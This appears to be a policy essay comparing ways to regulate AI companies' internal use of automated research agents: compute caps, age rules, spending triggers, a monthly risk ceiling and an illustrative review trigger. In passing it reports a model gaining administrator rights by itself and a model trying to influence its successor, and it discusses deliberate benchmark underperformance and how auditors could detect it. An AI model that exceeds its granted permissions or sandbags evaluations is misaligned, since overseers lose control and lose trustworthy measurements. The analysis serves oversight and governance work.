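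Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition: restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow progress, it should still work when companies redescribe their projects, and experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. They stop short of counting everything an AI company does, although that would be simplest, because they want companies to be able to use the rest of their computing for safety research and for public access, which spreads power and knowledge about what models can do.

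They would rather count a harmless project by mistake than miss one that speeds up progress, and they treat activities that need very little computing as negligible. Ignoring those activities makes the rule easier to enforce, but it could miss a few agents that spend weeks thinking up a better training method and testing it on tiny models.

Lifland and colleagues suggested a way to avoid most of the classification. A company would have to use at least 70% of its computing for customers and 25% for safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results from that research. It could still disguise capabilities research as safety work, but it would pay for all of the work and its competitors would get the results for free.

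A company might not test safety methods on its best models if it had to publish the code. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%, let auditors approve exceptions, and raise the share once the system produced useful safety research without much capabilities progress.

### Caps compared with age rules

In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued for blocking internal use of new models instead of moving computing away from research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a reply by Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, rates caps on research computing about as good as rules based on a model's age, or slightly better. Setting politics aside, they prefer a combination, but they consider the two so close that supporters should push for whichever is clearly more feasible. Both men had helped propose both kinds of rule, so this is not an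 independent assessment.

The rules differ mainly in when they slow research. A cap takes effect as soon as a company has to give up chips. An age rule, like a waiting period, has more effect once each new model is far better than the last. Lifland and colleagues think time gained later is more valuable, because rushing is more dangerous then and the AI available can help more with safety. A constant cap adds most of its extra time earlier. Lifland and colleagues also think an age rule might appeal to people who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research, since it would be a small burden if those doubts are correct.

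A cap lets a company use its newest model for internal research straight away but limits how many agents it can run, while an age rule allows any number of agents once the model is old enough. Neither rule stops the company from giving those agents wider permissions.

### Regulating a company by what it spends

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers rather than particular models. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced, general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Regulators could then look at everything such a company does, including its security, its internal use of models and its checks on employees.

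The company might have to report at regular intervals any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to make its AI substantially more capable or to add a substantial risk of severe harm. This would apply whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a better scaffold. But the company would still decide which changes were major, so a series of small ones could go unreported until the next regular report.

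Assessing the whole company can also reveal risks that tests of separate models miss. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a company has a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Together they could pose a serious risk, even though each might look acceptable alone.

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the $1 billion figure only as an illustration. It would cover OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, but would exempt a company with a research budget of $900 million, even though that company could afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP for about $225 million. A spending trigger therefore works for internal use by the largest developers but does little about smaller companies that benefit from cheaper training. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier.

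They are less worried that a large developer could avoid the rules by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious.

### A monthly ceiling on risk

Lifland and colleagues prefer to limit risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a given period leads to an existential catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to keep it below a limit, such as 1% a month.

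Unlike a research cap, this would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design, or for withdrawing a model it had caught trying to influence its successor. Either step could lower the company's estimated risk.

The 1% monthly limit comes from an example in which dangerous AI development lasts 18 months and, at full speed, carries a 75% chance of an AI takeover. Lifland and colleagues suppose that regulation could reduce that chance to about 40% with three leading companies. If each company runs a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the combined risk is 1 − 0.99^54, or 42%. Lifland and colleagues call the monthly limit enormously high and compare it with the US aviation standard for catastrophic failures, which allows a chance of one in a billion per flight-hour.

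But a monthly limit doesn't cap the total risk. If regulation stretched the same development over three years, three companies at 1% a month would run a combined risk of 66%, not far below the 75% that the rule was meant to avoid. The government would have to lower the monthly limit as development took longer, or also set a limit for the whole period.

Nobody could check the assessors' estimates against experience either. By the rule for clean tests, showing that the monthly risk was below 1% would take 300 company-months without a catastrophe, which is more than eight years for three companies. One assessor could also decide the outcome. If three assessors with equal weight put the risk at 0.1%, 0.4% and 3%, the average is just under 1.2%, and the company fails because of the third estimate.

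Lifland and colleagues expect companies to pressure assessors, and warn that a hostile government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. A compute cap is harder to abuse this way because it applies equally to everyone. The necessary estimates don't exist yet, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report* gave no numerical ones.

### An illustration of a combined trigger

None of these rules specifies exactly when a company should reassess a model it already uses. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) suggested that regulators identify automated research activities likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that exceeded a threshold would have an incentive to move resources to other work, such as new applications. Exceeding a threshold could also trigger a new assessment.

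Such a rule should also cover tools, because a model's abilities in use depend heavily on them, as Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out. The EU's Code of Practice already covers changes in tools, but it leaves companies to judge whether a change is big enough.

The trigger below uses fixed numbers instead. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. A company reviews a model before internal use begins, and must review it again as soon as one of these things has happened since the last review:

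- agents using the model have worked for 1 million hours, about 50 times as long as the agents in Anthropic's DNA search
- further post-training has used 1% as much compute as the original training
- the model's score on a fixed set of research tasks has risen by five percentage points
- agents have gained permission to change a system on a list that includes training code, monitoring and payments
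- 90 days have passed

All the counts restart when a review begins.

The hypothetical model finishes training at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold and below California's. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic said its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. A commenter replied that this applies to most of the Claude models released in 2026, and that the largest may still have used more. It is therefore plausible that a very capable model would use 8 × 10^25 FLOP, though people often associate leading models with about 10^27.

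The company runs an average of 100 agents around the clock in the first month, 300 in the second, 1,000 in the third and 1,500 in the fourth. A successor arrives in the fifth month, and the average falls to 300 that month and 100 in the sixth.

| Day | What happens | Review required because of | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Training has ended and internal use begins | First use | 8.00 × 10^25 |
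| 50 | A new scaffold raises the research score from 30% to 36% | Benchmark gain | 8.00 × 10^25 |
| 75 | Agents gain permission to change training code | Wider permissions | 8.00 × 10^25 |
| 108 | Agents pass 1 million hours of work since day 75 | Agent-hours | 8.00 × 10^25 |
| 130 | A reinforcement learning run passes 1% of the original compute | Post-training | 8.08 × 10^25 |
| 180 | The six months end | None, with the next review due by day 220 | 8.12 × 10^25 |

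A training-compute threshold would have missed almost all of this. The model crossed the EU threshold before anyone used it and never reached California's. Over the six months, its agents did nearly 2.4 million hours of work, while its total training compute rose by 1.5%, all from one three-week training run.

The calendar limit never triggers a review because another trigger always does so first. If a few dozen researchers had used the model lightly and nobody had changed it, the only reviews after the first would have been on days 90 and 180.

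The review on day 130 falls awkwardly, a week before the training run ends. Testing the finished version on day 137 would make more sense, as long as nobody uses the new weights before then.

### Where the combined trigger could fail

Every condition has weaknesses, but they differ enough that a company would have trouble exploiting all of them at once.

| Condition | How a company could get around it | Cost | What a report could reveal | Likely false alarm |
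|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | Run faster agents that do more each hour | Low once the company keeps a log | How much it relies on AI | Large amounts of routine work |
| Post-training compute | Train another model on this one's answers | Low once the company keeps a log | The size of its training runs | Training that changes little |
| Benchmark gain | Test the model in a poor scaffold | Thousands of dollars per test | Progress on research tasks | Chance differences in scores |
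| Wider permissions | Request broad access at the first review | Low, using existing access records | How it organises its systems | Access that agents never use |
| 90 days | Make big changes just after a review | A full review each quarter | Very little | A model that hasn't changed |

The reviews would take much more work than the counting. The EU Code treats 20 business days, or four weeks, as enough time for most evaluations. If each review took that long, the one that began on day 50 in the example would still have three days left when the next fell due on day 75. Anthropic stopped testing every three months partly because its teams needed more time, and this schedule is far more demanding.

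A company could reduce the work by testing only what has changed. When agents gain access to training code, it could test the controls on that code. After a million agent-hours, it could search its logs for incidents and check whether its monitoring had missed any. Each review would restart only the count that prompted it, and the company would do a full assessment every 90 days. In the example, the company would search its logs on days 90 and 118 instead of on day 108.

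Companies could evade a rule that counts post-training compute by improving a model in other ways. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several, including training one model on another's answers and expanding an existing model. To prevent this, a regulator would have to carry the original model's count over to any model built from it.

A company could also split one large training job into several that look unrelated. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect this. A developer with its own data centres may have no outside provider to detect it, so an auditor would need access to the developer's logs.

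How a company counts compute also affects its safety work. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, recommends accounting rules that don't discourage companies from reducing risk. If training a model to refuse dangerous requests counts towards the 1%, a company near the limit might postpone it to avoid a review. But excluding safety training means somebody has to decide what qualifies. A simple compromise would be to exclude any training that fixes a fault found in a review, provided that the company tests the result before the review ends.

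A company might also train its model to do badly on the research tasks. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of such training, and by fine-tuning the model on similar tasks, since a model that already has the ability should improve unusually fast. A company that tests with an outdated scaffold is harder to accuse of cheating, so the rule should require testing with the scaffold that the company's own staff use.

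Random variation in scores is a bigger problem for the benchmark condition than cheating. Suppose the test has 200 tasks, the model attempts each once, and its true success rate stays at 30%. A second test would show a gain of five points or more about one time in seven, so weekly tests would soon trigger a needless review. With ten attempts at each task, a false gain of that size would almost never appear, but each test would cost $20,000 at the $10 per attempt that the UK AI Security Institute reported for its long cyber tasks.

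Permissions are easy to count because access systems record who may do what. But the record shows only what the company has allowed, so it can miss a case like the one at OpenAI in which a model gained administrator rights by itself. A trigger based on permissions also gives companies a reason to ask on the first day for every permission they might later want. A regulator could prevent that by making unused permissions lapse after 30 days.

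Companies could keep most of the figures private. The public needs to know only that a review took place, which condition prompted it and whether the company passed, while an auditor checks the counts. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that would monitor network traffic, rerun some of the work to check it, and release only a disclosure in a format agreed beforehand. That would protect a company's methods, but competitors could still learn from the dates of its reviews. For example, two agent-hour reviews within a month would suggest that the company had recently put many more agents to work.
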